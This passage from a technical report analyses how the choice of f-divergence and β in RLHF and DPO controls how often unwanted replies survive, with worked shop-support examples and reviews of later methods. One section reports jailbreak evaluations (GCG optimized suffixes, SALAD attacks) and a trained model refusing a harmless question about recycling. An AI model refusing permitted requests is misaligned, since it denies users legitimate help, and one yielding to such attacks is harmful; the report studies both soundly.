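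When the reward has only two levels, such as pass or fail, the total leak rate therefore determines the whole distribution. If a developer tunes β separately for each divergence until the leak rates match, the optima are identical. Changing the divergence at a given β changes how much leaks, but not which unwanted outputs leak or which acceptable ones survive. The distributions can still differ during training, before the model reaches the optimum.

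An entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability widely, does change the proportions. It is meant to preserve variety among good replies, but it also makes rare bad ones more common. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a reverse KL penalty of weight β and a bonus of weight η, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)), so the bonus flattens the reference model's distribution. With β = η = 0.125, rewards have the same influence as with β = 0.25 alone, but open insults fall from nine times as likely as sarcasm to three times, and the sarcasm rate rises from 0.02% to 0.14%.

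### A near miss

Real scores are rarely all-or-nothing. Suppose the scorer gives sarcasm 0.8, since it looks much like a polite reply, and leaves the other rewards alone. At β = 0.25 the optima become:

| Regularizer | Sarcasm (reward 0.8) | Open insults (reward 0) | Sarcasm's share of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Chi-square | 0.31% | 0 | 100% |
| Reverse KL | 0.50% | 0.18% | 73% |
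| α = ½ | 0.54% | 1.03% | 35% |
| Forward KL | 0.58% | 1.83% | 24% |

The sarcasm rates differ by at most a factor of two, while the rates of open insults range from zero to 1.83%. Chi-square and reverse KL concentrate the remaining bad behavior in borderline outputs, whereas forward KL leaves substantial probability on outputs that the scorer rated as clearly bad.

Part of this is a difference in strength, because the total leak rates differ too. Tuning β until each total is 0.5% removes that part:

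| Regularizer | β | Sarcasm | Open insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.330 | 0.50% | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.207 | 0.42% | 0.08% |
| α = ½ | 0.098 | 0.26% | 0.24% |
| Forward KL | 0.039 | 0.16% | 0.34% |

The pattern holds, so the divergence does affect where the leaks are once rewards take more than two values. Lowering β further does not make forward KL behave like the others. For small β, each output's leak under forward KL is proportional to its reference probability divided by its reward gap, which is 0.01/0.2 for sarcasm and 0.09/1 for open insults. Open insults make up at least 64% of the leaks at every β. Under reverse KL, sarcasm leaks more than open insults once β is below 0.36, and it makes up nearly all the leaks as β approaches zero.

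The better pattern depends on what a near miss is. Concentrating the leaks at a score of 0.8 is an advantage if those replies are only slightly objectionable, but dangerous if the scorer has overrated harmful ones.

### The cost to acceptable outputs

These formulas use only rewards and reference probabilities, with no information about which outputs are acceptable. Since f′ rises with u, a higher reward means a higher ratio, whatever the divergence. An acceptable output that scores below a near miss therefore loses proportionally more than the near miss, or the same proportion if both fall to zero.

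Suppose that customers like replacements less than refunds, so B scores 0.7 while sarcasm still scores 0.8. At β = 0.15:

| Regularizer | Refunds (1) | Replacements (0.7) | Sarcasm (0.8) | Open insults (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 1% | 9% |
| Chi-square | 99.7% | 0 | 0.33% | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 93.3% | 6.3% | 0.41% | 0.02% |
| α = ½ | 89.9% | 9.1% | 0.45% | 0.52% |
| Forward KL | 87.1% | 11.2% | 0.49% | 1.22% |

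Chi-square regularization removes a good kind of reply but keeps the sarcasm. The sarcasm disappears only when β is 0.12 or less, and then only refunds remain. This is mode dropping, caused by the objective itself rather than by a limited model or unlucky training.

At equal β, then, forward KL preserves replacements best, but the order can reverse when the regularizers are compared at an equal leak rate. For example, suppose sarcasm's reward returns to 0, the reward for replacements stays at 0.7, and each regularizer is tuned so that both kinds of insult together make up 0.1% of replies. Replacements then make up 26% of replies under chi-square, 10% under reverse KL, 2.4% under α = ½ and 1.0% under forward KL.

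The suppression laws explain why. Forward KL needs β ≈ 0.01 to cut the insults to a hundredth of their former probability, and at that value it also cuts any response with a reward 0.3 below the top to about a thirtieth. Reverse KL reaches the same leak rate at β ≈ 0.2, where replacements keep a third of their reference probability, and chi-square reaches it at β ≈ 0.82, where they keep 87%.

The usual advice to choose forward KL for variety holds at a fixed β, but a developer who has to meet a fixed leak rate may lose more variety with forward KL than with the alternatives. This result depends on the unwanted outputs scoring well below the acceptable ones. It also depends on tuning, because chi-square removes replacements altogether once β drops to 0.18, whereas reverse KL still keeps 2.4% at β = 0.1.

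### Whether the zero is attainable

Because it uses a softmax, a trained language model can only approach the chi-square optimum. How close it gets depends on the training, and the formula does not guarantee what remains.

Sampling can get closer to the chi-square optimum. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a method that draws from this optimum without training a new policy. The method samples N responses from the reference model, scores them, and finds the reward cutoff below which the optimum gives responses zero probability. It then samples from the reference model again and accepts each response with a probability that rises in proportion to its reward above the cutoff.

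We can find the cutoff by sorting the outputs by reward. On each pass, we add up reference probability times reward over the remaining outputs, subtract β, and divide by their total reference probability. If the result is above the lowest remaining reward, we remove the outputs with that reward and repeat. In the near-miss example at β = 0.25, the first pass gives 0.908 − 0.25 = 0.658, which is above open insults' reward of 0, so we remove open insults. The second pass gives 0.658/0.91 ≈ 0.723, which is below sarcasm's reward of 0.8, so sarcasm stays.

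The number of draws needed grows roughly as the reward range divided by β. Under reverse KL, it can grow exponentially in that ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the first is on the order of 20 draws, while reverse KL can require as many as e^20, or about 500 million.

If the procedure rejects all N draws, it returns a fresh response from the reference model without checking it, so the suppressed behavior can reappear. In the two-level example, a limit of three draws would produce an insult about once in 10,000 replies, even with the exact cutoff. Returning a fixed refusal instead would be safer.

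In preference optimization, the exact zero causes a different problem. Huang and colleagues explain that once an output's probability is zero, we can no longer recover its reward from π/π_ref. They fix this by adding a KL penalty to the chi-square penalty, which makes f′(u) equal to u + log u up to a constant. Large ratios then grow only linearly with reward, as under chi-square, while small ratios shrink exponentially, as under reverse KL.

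The mixture brings leaks back. In the two-level example at β = 0.25, it leaks 0.58%, more than either penalty alone, because the two penalties add up and hold the policy closer to the reference model. But Huang and colleagues show that their theoretical guarantees still hold with a smaller weight on the KL part. At one tenth of the weight, the leak rate in the example falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Exact zeros have had mixed results outside language models. Sparsemax, a rule for choosing actions in reinforcement learning, is the chi-square formula with a uniform reference. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists automatic pruning of bad actions as a reported benefit of this family. But Zhu and colleagues say that policies regularized only by the corresponding entropy often perform worse than existing methods. Their own gains on 35 Atari games came from penalizing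 departures from the previous policy.

### Why equal β is not equal strength

All members of the alpha family have the same curvature at u = 1, where f″ = 1. When β is large, every ratio stays near 1 and is approximately 1 + (r − average reward)/β, whichever divergence is in use. That is why the leak rates at β = 2 are so close. Suppression pushes ratios far from 1, and there the shared curvature no longer helps. In the two-level example, these are the values of β that give two chosen leak rates:

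| Regularizer | β for a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 | β for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Reverse KL | 0.212 | 0.086 |
| α = ½ | 0.055 | 0.0016 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.00001 |

No fixed factor converts a β for reverse KL into an equivalent β for forward KL, because forward KL needs a β about 21 times smaller for the first leak rate and about 8,600 times smaller for the second.

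Outside the alpha family, the curvature also differs, so a constant factor in a divergence's definition can change the ranking. Jensen–Shannon divergence, as defined in this report, has f″(1) = ¼. At β = 0.25 it leaks 0.0018%, far less than reverse KL, although people often describe it as a compromise between the two KLs. Multiplying its β by four to match the curvature raises the leak rate to 0.76%, which is between the rates for the two KLs.

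For any rewards and any f-divergence that leaves every output some probability, Zhang and Ba construct a second set of rewards that gives the same optimum under reverse KL. For forward KL, the equivalent reward is −β · log(Λ − r) plus a constant. In the near-miss example at β = 0.25, this shrinks the reward gap between a refund and an open insult from 1 to 0.42, but the gap between a refund and sarcasm only from 0.2 to 0.16. Forward KL thus gives the same result as reverse KL with a scorer that penalizes the worst outputs less. Chi-square instead widens the gap of 0.2 to 0.32 and the gap of 1 to infinity.

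A developer could therefore get much the same effect by keeping reverse KL and rescaling the rewards. The exact transformation is hard to use because Λ differs from prompt to prompt.

Some methods set a budget for the divergence and let β adjust. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its target as the policy with the highest reward whose f-divergence from the reference model stays within a budget. A budget is easier to interpret for one divergence but doesn't make different divergences comparable. In the two-level example, a budget of 0.1 can lower the leak rate to about 0.09% under reverse KL and 1.7% under forward KL. Under chi-square, removing the insults completely requires a divergence of only 0.056.

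The same difficulty affects published comparisons. In experiments on movie reviews, Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every divergence in their version of DPO. Outputs varied most under forward KL and least under reverse KL. At that β in the two-level example, forward KL leaves 0.92% on insults and reverse KL leaves 0.0005%, so the forward KL policy is also much closer to its starting point. Some of the extra variety may come from that closeness. A fairer test would tune β separately for each divergence until the measured leak rates match, then compare how much of the acceptable behavior remains.

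## Choosing the divergence in a preference loss

The formula for the optimum turns rewards into a policy, and preference losses invert it to calculate the rewards that a given policy implies.

### From the optimum to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. They started from the reverse KL optimum,

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ratio u = π/π_ref:

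r(y) = β · log u(y) + β · log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to add up. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z appears in both, so it cancels. Let u_w be the ratio for the chosen response and u_l the ratio for the rejected one. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is then σ(β · log u_w − β · log u_l), where σ is the logistic function. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability:

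loss = −log σ(β · log u_w − β · log u_l)

Suppose people chose a refund over an insult. Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training cuts the insult's probability to a hundredth of its original value and leaves the refund's unchanged, the predicted probability rises to 61% at β = 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.49.

The version for other divergences, f-DPO, comes from Wang and colleagues. At the optimum, r(y) − β · f′(u) equals the same number λ for every response with positive probability. So r(y) = β · f′(u) + λ, and λ cancels within a pair just as β · log Z did:

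loss = −log σ(β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l))

In code, the only change from DPO is replacing log u with f′(u), which is −1/u for forward KL and ½ log(2u/(1+u)) for Jensen–Shannon. If a normalizing constant replaced λ, the cancellation would work only for reverse KL.

### The condition at zero

The derivation fails for any response with zero probability at the optimum. Such a response can have any net gain below λ, so the reward formula needs a correction that varies by response and does not cancel.

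In the two-level shop example with chi-square and β = 0.25, the optimum raises refunds to 1.11 times their reference probability and removes insults. The true reward gap is 1, but the formula gives 0.25 · (0.11 + 1) = 0.28. It gives the same result for any insult bad enough to be removed. A developer who used the chi-square formula would therefore be fitting the wrong objective. To reach a gap of 1, the two probability ratios would have to differ by 4, but a reply that starts at 60% can't exceed a ratio of 1.67.

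Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at u = 0. This allows reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences between the two KLs, but excludes chi-square and total variation. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed that for any smooth f, convex or not, whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. They also proved that this condition is equivalent to every optimum giving every response some probability.

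So the condition that makes the loss computable also rules out exact suppression, for any finite rewards and any β. The chi-square variant of DPO meets this condition only because it adds a KL term.

The divergences differ in how much probability they leave on the dispreferred reply. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer the refund to the insult, the refund keeps its reference probability, and β = 0.1. Fitting the loss under reverse KL leaves the insult with about 10⁻¹³ of its reference probability, and Jensen–Shannon leaves even less. Forward KL leaves 3.3%, so an insult with a reference probability of 10% still appears once in 300 replies. Raising the agreement to 99% reduces that only to once in 470.

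If annotators always prefer the refund, no finite reward gap fits the data, and the loss keeps falling as the insult's probability approaches zero. The insult's remaining probability then depends on the size of the loss's gradient and when the developer stops training.

### Which loss keeps pushing

Let the push be the rate at which the loss falls as the rejected response's log probability falls. Differentiating the loss gives

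push = β · u_l · f″(u_l) · σ(−m)

where m is the margin β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l). The last factor is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong preference, so it shrinks as the pair becomes easier. The factor u · f″(u) depends on the divergence. As the ratio goes from 1 to 0.01, it stays at 1 under reverse KL, rises from 1 to 100 under forward KL, and rises from 0.25 to 0.50 under Jensen–Shannon. With β = 0.1 and the chosen response held at a ratio of 1, the full push is:

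| Ratio of the rejected response | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.289 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.0005 | 0.022 |

Forward KL pushes hardest at first and then almost stops. Its margin contains 1/u_l, so at a ratio of 0.01 the margin is 9.9 and the loss is nearly zero. Reverse KL still has a push of 0.020 at a ratio of one in a million. Jensen–Shannon's push starts weak but does not fade over this range.

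The ratio at which forward KL stalls depends on β. At β = 0.01 and a ratio of 0.01, its push is 0.27, compared with 0.005 for reverse KL. Forward KL stalls roughly when the ratio is well below β, which matches the optimum, where a bad output keeps a share proportional to β.

These ratios are for whole responses, which makes early stopping a bigger problem because small changes to each token's probability multiply. A 100-token insult reaches a ratio of 0.01 when each of its tokens becomes about 4.5% less likely on average. At β = 0.1, the forward KL loss for that pair is then close to zero, although the model may be nearly as likely as before to insult the customer in other words.

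### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on three datasets. For movie reviews, they trained GPT-2-large and scored the sentiment of its output with a separate classifier. They compared f-DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same divergence regularizers for both. f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same amount of divergence from the reference model, even though PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

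The more informative test used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the human preferences. The variety measures come from 25 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 with the least likely tokens excluded. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats.

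| Regularizer | α | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0 | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | none | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha-divergence | 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha-divergence | 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha-divergence | 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
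| Forward KL | 1 | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Variety rises and accuracy falls as the divergence moves toward forward KL. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about three points. If so, the accuracies of reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by a single pair, and the order of the three alpha-divergences means little. The 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is too large to be noise.

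Forward KL's 54.3% is barely better than guessing, and the early stall might explain why. A policy that has learned so little is also likely to be close to the reference model, which would account for some of its variety. A difference in scale between the divergences can't explain the low figure, because f′ rises with u for every divergence in the table, so a pair's margin is positive whenever the chosen response has the higher ratio.

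Temperature affected variety far more than the divergence did. Under reverse KL, distinct-2 rose from 0.06 at temperature 0.6 to 0.66 at temperature 1.4. Someone who only wants more varied replies can raise the temperature without retraining, though this also makes rare unwanted replies more common.

On the third dataset, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 judging the answers, f-DPO did as well as PPO or better. Jensen–Shannon beat reverse KL here, although it was slightly less accurate on the human preferences, and forward KL came last.

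Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They proved that the divergence from the starting model limits how much training can increase calibration error. For KL, the bound is 2√(2·KL). It exceeds 1, the largest possible error, once the KL passes 0.125, so it is uninformative for a policy that has moved a typical distance from the starting model. In the experiments, calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β.

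None of these experiments counted unwanted outputs. The preference data included harmful replies, but a model can rank two replies as annotators did and still often produce the worse one.

### Later variations

Three later methods change the regularizer or the loss in other ways.

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) introduces H-DPO, which splits reverse KL into the policy's negative entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference model, then multiplies the entropy part by a coefficient c. The coefficient is written α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the alpha family. The optimum becomes proportional to π_ref^(1/c) · exp(r/(cβ)), so a c below 1 sharpens the policy, as an entropy bonus with its sign reversed would.

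In the two-level shop example at β = 0.25, setting c to 0.8 lowers the leak rate from 0.20% to 0.047% and replacements from 33% to 30%. Most of the improvement comes from the stronger influence of the reward, since ordinary reverse KL at β = 0.2 already lowers the leak rate to 0.075%. The rest comes from sharpening, which helps only because insults are rarer than acceptable replies in the reference model. Sharpening would favor the unwanted reply if it were the more common one there.

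Omura and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and measured its performance on mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, as well as the variety of its outputs. With c = 0.9, the score on grade-school mathematics rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, a difference within the spread of their runs, and instruction-following rose from 59.6% to 60.9%. Entropy fell from 1.32 to 1.11. They did not report how often the models produced harmful outputs.

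*APO* (α-divergence preference optimization) trains on individually marked answers rather than preference pairs, despite its name. For each mathematics problem, the policy samples eight answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training fits the policy to a distribution that favors the right ones. The value of α selects the loss used for this fit, and there is no penalty for leaving a fixed reference model. One version starts near forward KL, at α = 0.9, and moves toward α = 0.35 only while the policy is confident and improving. The aim is to find several good kinds of answer before concentrating on any of them.

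On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, all variants and baselines ended with similar rewards of about 0.6 to 0.7. Theory predicts similar rewards when the policy can match the target, and a distribution over eight sampled answers is easy to match. Values of α below about 0.3 consistently made the policy's entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward. *APO* reports only reward on problems with checkable answers, so it gives no evidence about rare harmful outputs.

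Pipano and colleagues used their exact condition to build SquaredPO, which takes f(u) = (log u)²/2. Its f′ is (log u)/u, which peaks at u = 2.72, so raising u for a chosen response beyond that does not lower the loss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the untrained model. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8%. After four passes, DPO's win rate had fallen to 34.7%, while SquaredPO's was 51.0%.

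SquaredPO clearly degrades less with overtraining, but its win rate of 51% means that it hardly improved on the starting model. It also suppresses rejected responses only weakly. At their β of 0.01, with the chosen response at its reference probability, a reward gap of 1 leaves the rejected response with 3.4% of its reference probability, compared with 1% for forward KL and a fraction of about 10⁻⁴³ for DPO. They measured quality and how probability moved on training pairs, but not how often the model produced unwanted outputs.

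### A divergence between safe and harmful responses

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that common preference losses in effect estimate the divergence between two sets of responses, the chosen (safe) and the rejected (harmful). This is a third use of a divergence, alongside penalizing distance from the reference model and measuring distance from a target.

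The argument relies on a standard way to estimate an f-divergence from samples. The method gives every response a score T, then takes the average of T over the safe responses minus the average of f*(T) over the harmful ones, where f* is the convex conjugate of f. The result never exceeds the divergence, and equals it when the scores are the best possible. If the scores are an increasing function of β · log u, searching for the best scores is the same as training the policy to make safe responses more likely and harmful ones less likely.

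Haldar and colleagues match existing methods to the divergences they estimate. KTO, which learns from responses labeled individually as good or bad, estimates total variation. BCO, which trains the policy as a classifier of good and bad responses, estimates Jensen–Shannon, and DPO estimates a divergence of its own. They also build a new loss from KL. They recommend replacing ordinary preference data with data in which the chosen response complies with a safe request or refuses a harmful one.

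Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested more divergences on such data in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often attacks got it to give harmful answers. One set of attacks appended optimized strings of text to harmful requests (GCG), and the other came from SALAD, a broad safety benchmark.

| Loss | Divergence between chosen and rejected responses | GCG attack success | SALAD attack success |
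|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | its own | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| KTO | total variation | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| BCO | Jensen–Shannon | 14.3% | 45.0% |
| New | total variation | 11.6% | 39.0% |
| New | Jensen–Shannon | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| New | KL(chosen \|\| rejected) | 22.1% | 56.5% |
| New | KL(rejected \|\| chosen) | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| New | Chi-square | 0.0% | 16.2% |

The differences are large, and scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. DPO did worst, which agrees with *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which mainly criticizes DPO's loss as poorly suited to learning refusals.

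The table does not rank regularizers, because chi-square has nearly the opposite effect at the optimum in this preference loss. Here, a response that occurs only among the rejected ones keeps some probability under chi-square but loses all of it under KL(chosen || rejected). When the divergences are used as regularizers, chi-square is the one that can remove an output completely.

The optimal policy does not explain the differences in the table either. The formulas in *f-GRPO & Beyond* imply that the two KL losses and the new Jensen–Shannon loss all have the same optimal policy, proportional to π_ref · (p₊/p₋)^(1/β), where p₊ and p₋ are a response's probabilities among the chosen and the rejected responses. Yet their attack success rates on SALAD range from 8.8% to 56.5%. KTO and the new total variation loss also share a divergence but differ by 29 points. These differences must come mostly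 from the course of training, including how strongly each loss changes the policy at a given setting. The ranking also changes with the model. Chi-square had the best overall robustness score of the new losses at 7 billion parameters but came fourth of six at 1.5 billion.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues also propose using the separation between a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts as a warning sign. The separation grows after alignment, and a larger one tends to go with fewer successful attacks. In a clear exception among the later results, two reinforcement learning runs had separations of 6.3 and 6.4 but SALAD attack success rates of 17% and 70%, so measuring the separation cannot replace testing the outputs.

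Attack success can also be low because a model refuses too many requests. One policy in the 2026 experiments, trained with GRPO against a learned reward model, refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The three general benchmarks test knowledge, instruction-following and reasoning, so they might not reveal that a model refuses harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

### What to choose

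None of the studies that measured harmful outputs varied the regularizer. The studies that did vary it measured reward, accuracy and variety instead, so the recommendations below rest on calculations and indirect results.

Reverse KL, which is ordinary DPO, is a reasonable default for suppression. It keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses, its leaks shrink exponentially as β falls, and it had the highest accuracy in the 2023 comparison. DPO did poorly against attacks, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. That result doesn't favor another regularizer, because the test didn't include f-DPO with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon. The weaker results after four passes are a reason to stop early.

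Jensen–Shannon is the easiest alternative to reverse KL to justify. It was nearly as accurate, gave slightly more varied replies and did better with the GPT-4 judge. A developer who switches should retune β, since the same β permits a larger departure from the reference model.

Forward KL and the alpha-divergences near it suit cases where losing acceptable variety is worse than an occasional bad reply. Strong suppression with them requires a much smaller β. With 95% agreement among annotators, cutting a rejected reply to a thousandth of its reference probability under forward KL requires β ≈ 0.003, and the extra variety may be lost at that value. The chi-square variant addresses unwanted outputs that the implied reward overrates. H-DPO is worth trying when the unwanted replies are already rare and some loss of variety is acceptable.

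If a developer can't accept even one leak, no loss in the f-DPO family is enough by itself. The developer also has to check each response before a user sees it, and the leak rate then depends on what the check misses.

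## Where probability moves during preference training

The calculations so far assume that a policy reaches the optimum of its objective. Preference training computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset, but it also changes the probability of every other response through shared parameters. Probability taken from suppressed responses can therefore move to responses whose probability would be almost unchanged at the optimum.

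### What the listed pairs leave open

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio u_w/u_l for each pair. If the preferred and rejected responses both fall to a tenth of their original probability, the loss stays the same, and the other nine tenths moves to responses that the loss does not include.

Suppose the shop's reference model gives a refund 90% of the time, insults the customer 10% of the time, and never asks for a card number. The true rewards are 1 for a refund and 0 for the other two. The preference data compare refunds with insults, and β is 0.25. Two policies then fit the data equally well:

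| Policy | Refund | Insult | Card request | DPO loss | Reverse KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Optimum | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.582 | 0.095 |
| Another perfect fit | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.582 | infinite |

A tester who counted only insults would prefer the last policy. Its KL is infinite because the reference model never asks for card numbers. If the reference model asked for them once in a million replies, the KL would be about 6.3.

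*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger version of this result. It assumes that the reward implied by a DPO policy has only a small average error on the responses the reference model produces. A policy can meet this condition and still have infinite reverse KL. The proof constructs one by lowering the implied reward of every covered response by a small amount δ. The probability of each covered response shrinks by a factor of e^(−δ/β), which leaves 1 − e^(−δ/β) of the probability for uncovered responses. With δ = 0.01, that is 3.9% at β = 0.25 and 63% at β = 0.01.

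DPO's guarantee therefore requires what Song and colleagues call global coverage, meaning no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The amount by which DPO can fall short of the optimum grows in proportion to C, which is very large for a language model because the reference model gives most strings almost no probability.

Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it computes the KL on the policy's own outputs. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the best policy's reverse KL is at most 2R/β, since otherwise the reference model would score higher on the regularized objective. A policy within this bound can still occasionally produce outputs that the reference model almost never does, because raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 to the reverse KL.

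### Measuring the KL on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing reverse KL penalty to DPO. At each step, the trainer computes the DPO loss on labeled pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses log(π/π_ref) on those samples to estimate the gradient of the penalty. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

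They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Training | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than PPO's.

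These experiments did not count unwanted outputs, and sampling is less useful for suppressing rare ones. In the shop example, half of the fresh replies would be card requests, so the penalty would quickly reduce them. If the policy made such a request once in 100,000 replies, most batches would contain none for the penalty to act on.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of the others, and the softmax makes these changes uneven. In the four-way version of the shop example, one gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log probability of sarcasm reduces the score of sarcasm by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and raises every other reply's score by that reply's current probability.

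| Reply | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| Replacement | 30% | +0.30 | 25.3% |
| Open insult | 9% | +0.09 | 6.2% |
| Sarcasm | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Refunds gain more than eight percentage points. Less than one of those comes from sarcasm, and the rest comes from replacements and open insults. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected response always loses probability and that the most likely other response always gains it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected response is unlikely to begin with.

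Here the gain goes to refunds, which is harmless except that replacements become less likely. But suppose an angry complaint gives open insults a probability of 60%, refunds 30%, replacements 9% and sarcasm 1%. The same step against sarcasm then raises open insults to 68.3% and cuts refunds to 25.3%. A step against open insults works much better. It cuts them to 43.9% and raises all three other replies, with refunds reaching 44.2%.

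A full DPO step also pushes the preferred response up. When both responses are single tokens and the trainer can adjust each score separately, the two pushes have exactly canceling effects on the other scores, so no squeezing occurs. With longer responses, the effects cancel only through the first token where the responses differ. After that, each remaining token of the rejected response gets only the downward push, and shared parameters can carry its effects into other contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their analysis of a single push. Negative preference optimization, an unlearning loss, has no upward push.

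Their experiments nevertheless show the predicted pattern. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on existing preference data and tracked several kinds of response, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability went, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The total log probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

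*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* adds that the process reinforces itself, because each push makes the rejected response less likely, which strengthens the squeezing. To counter this, Ren and Sutherland run supervised training on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one starts out more likely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The method makes sense when the rejected answer is merely the weaker of two decent ones, but a developer using it to suppress dangerous instructions would first have to train the model to write them.

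Later work confirmed the mechanism and tried to mitigate it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced squeezing in a bare softmax without a language model, and reduces the size of updates on very unlikely responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found the same problem in models that handle images and text, and attributes it to the unregulated push on easy rejected responses rather than to preference optimization as such. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer instead. Weakening the push on rare responses can also hinder suppression, because suppressed behavior that still appears, but rarely, then receives little further training.

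Removing the downward push altogether could hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that the push helps DPO generalize better than supervised training does.

### When the preferred response loses probability

In likelihood displacement, preferred responses become less likely while the preference loss falls. This happens easily because the loss depends on log probabilities. Cutting a rejected response from 1% to 0.1% improves the loss as much as raising a preferred one from 1% to 10%, but moves a tenth as much probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response therefore tends to dominate training, and that when both responses become less likely, the probability shifts to responses outside the data.

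Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that probability lost by the preferred response can move to responses of opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the exact token "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the probability went to variants such as "yes".

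A model represents the prompt as a vector h and each token as another vector, and it scores a token by taking the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction No − Never, in which most of the meaning the two tokens share cancels.

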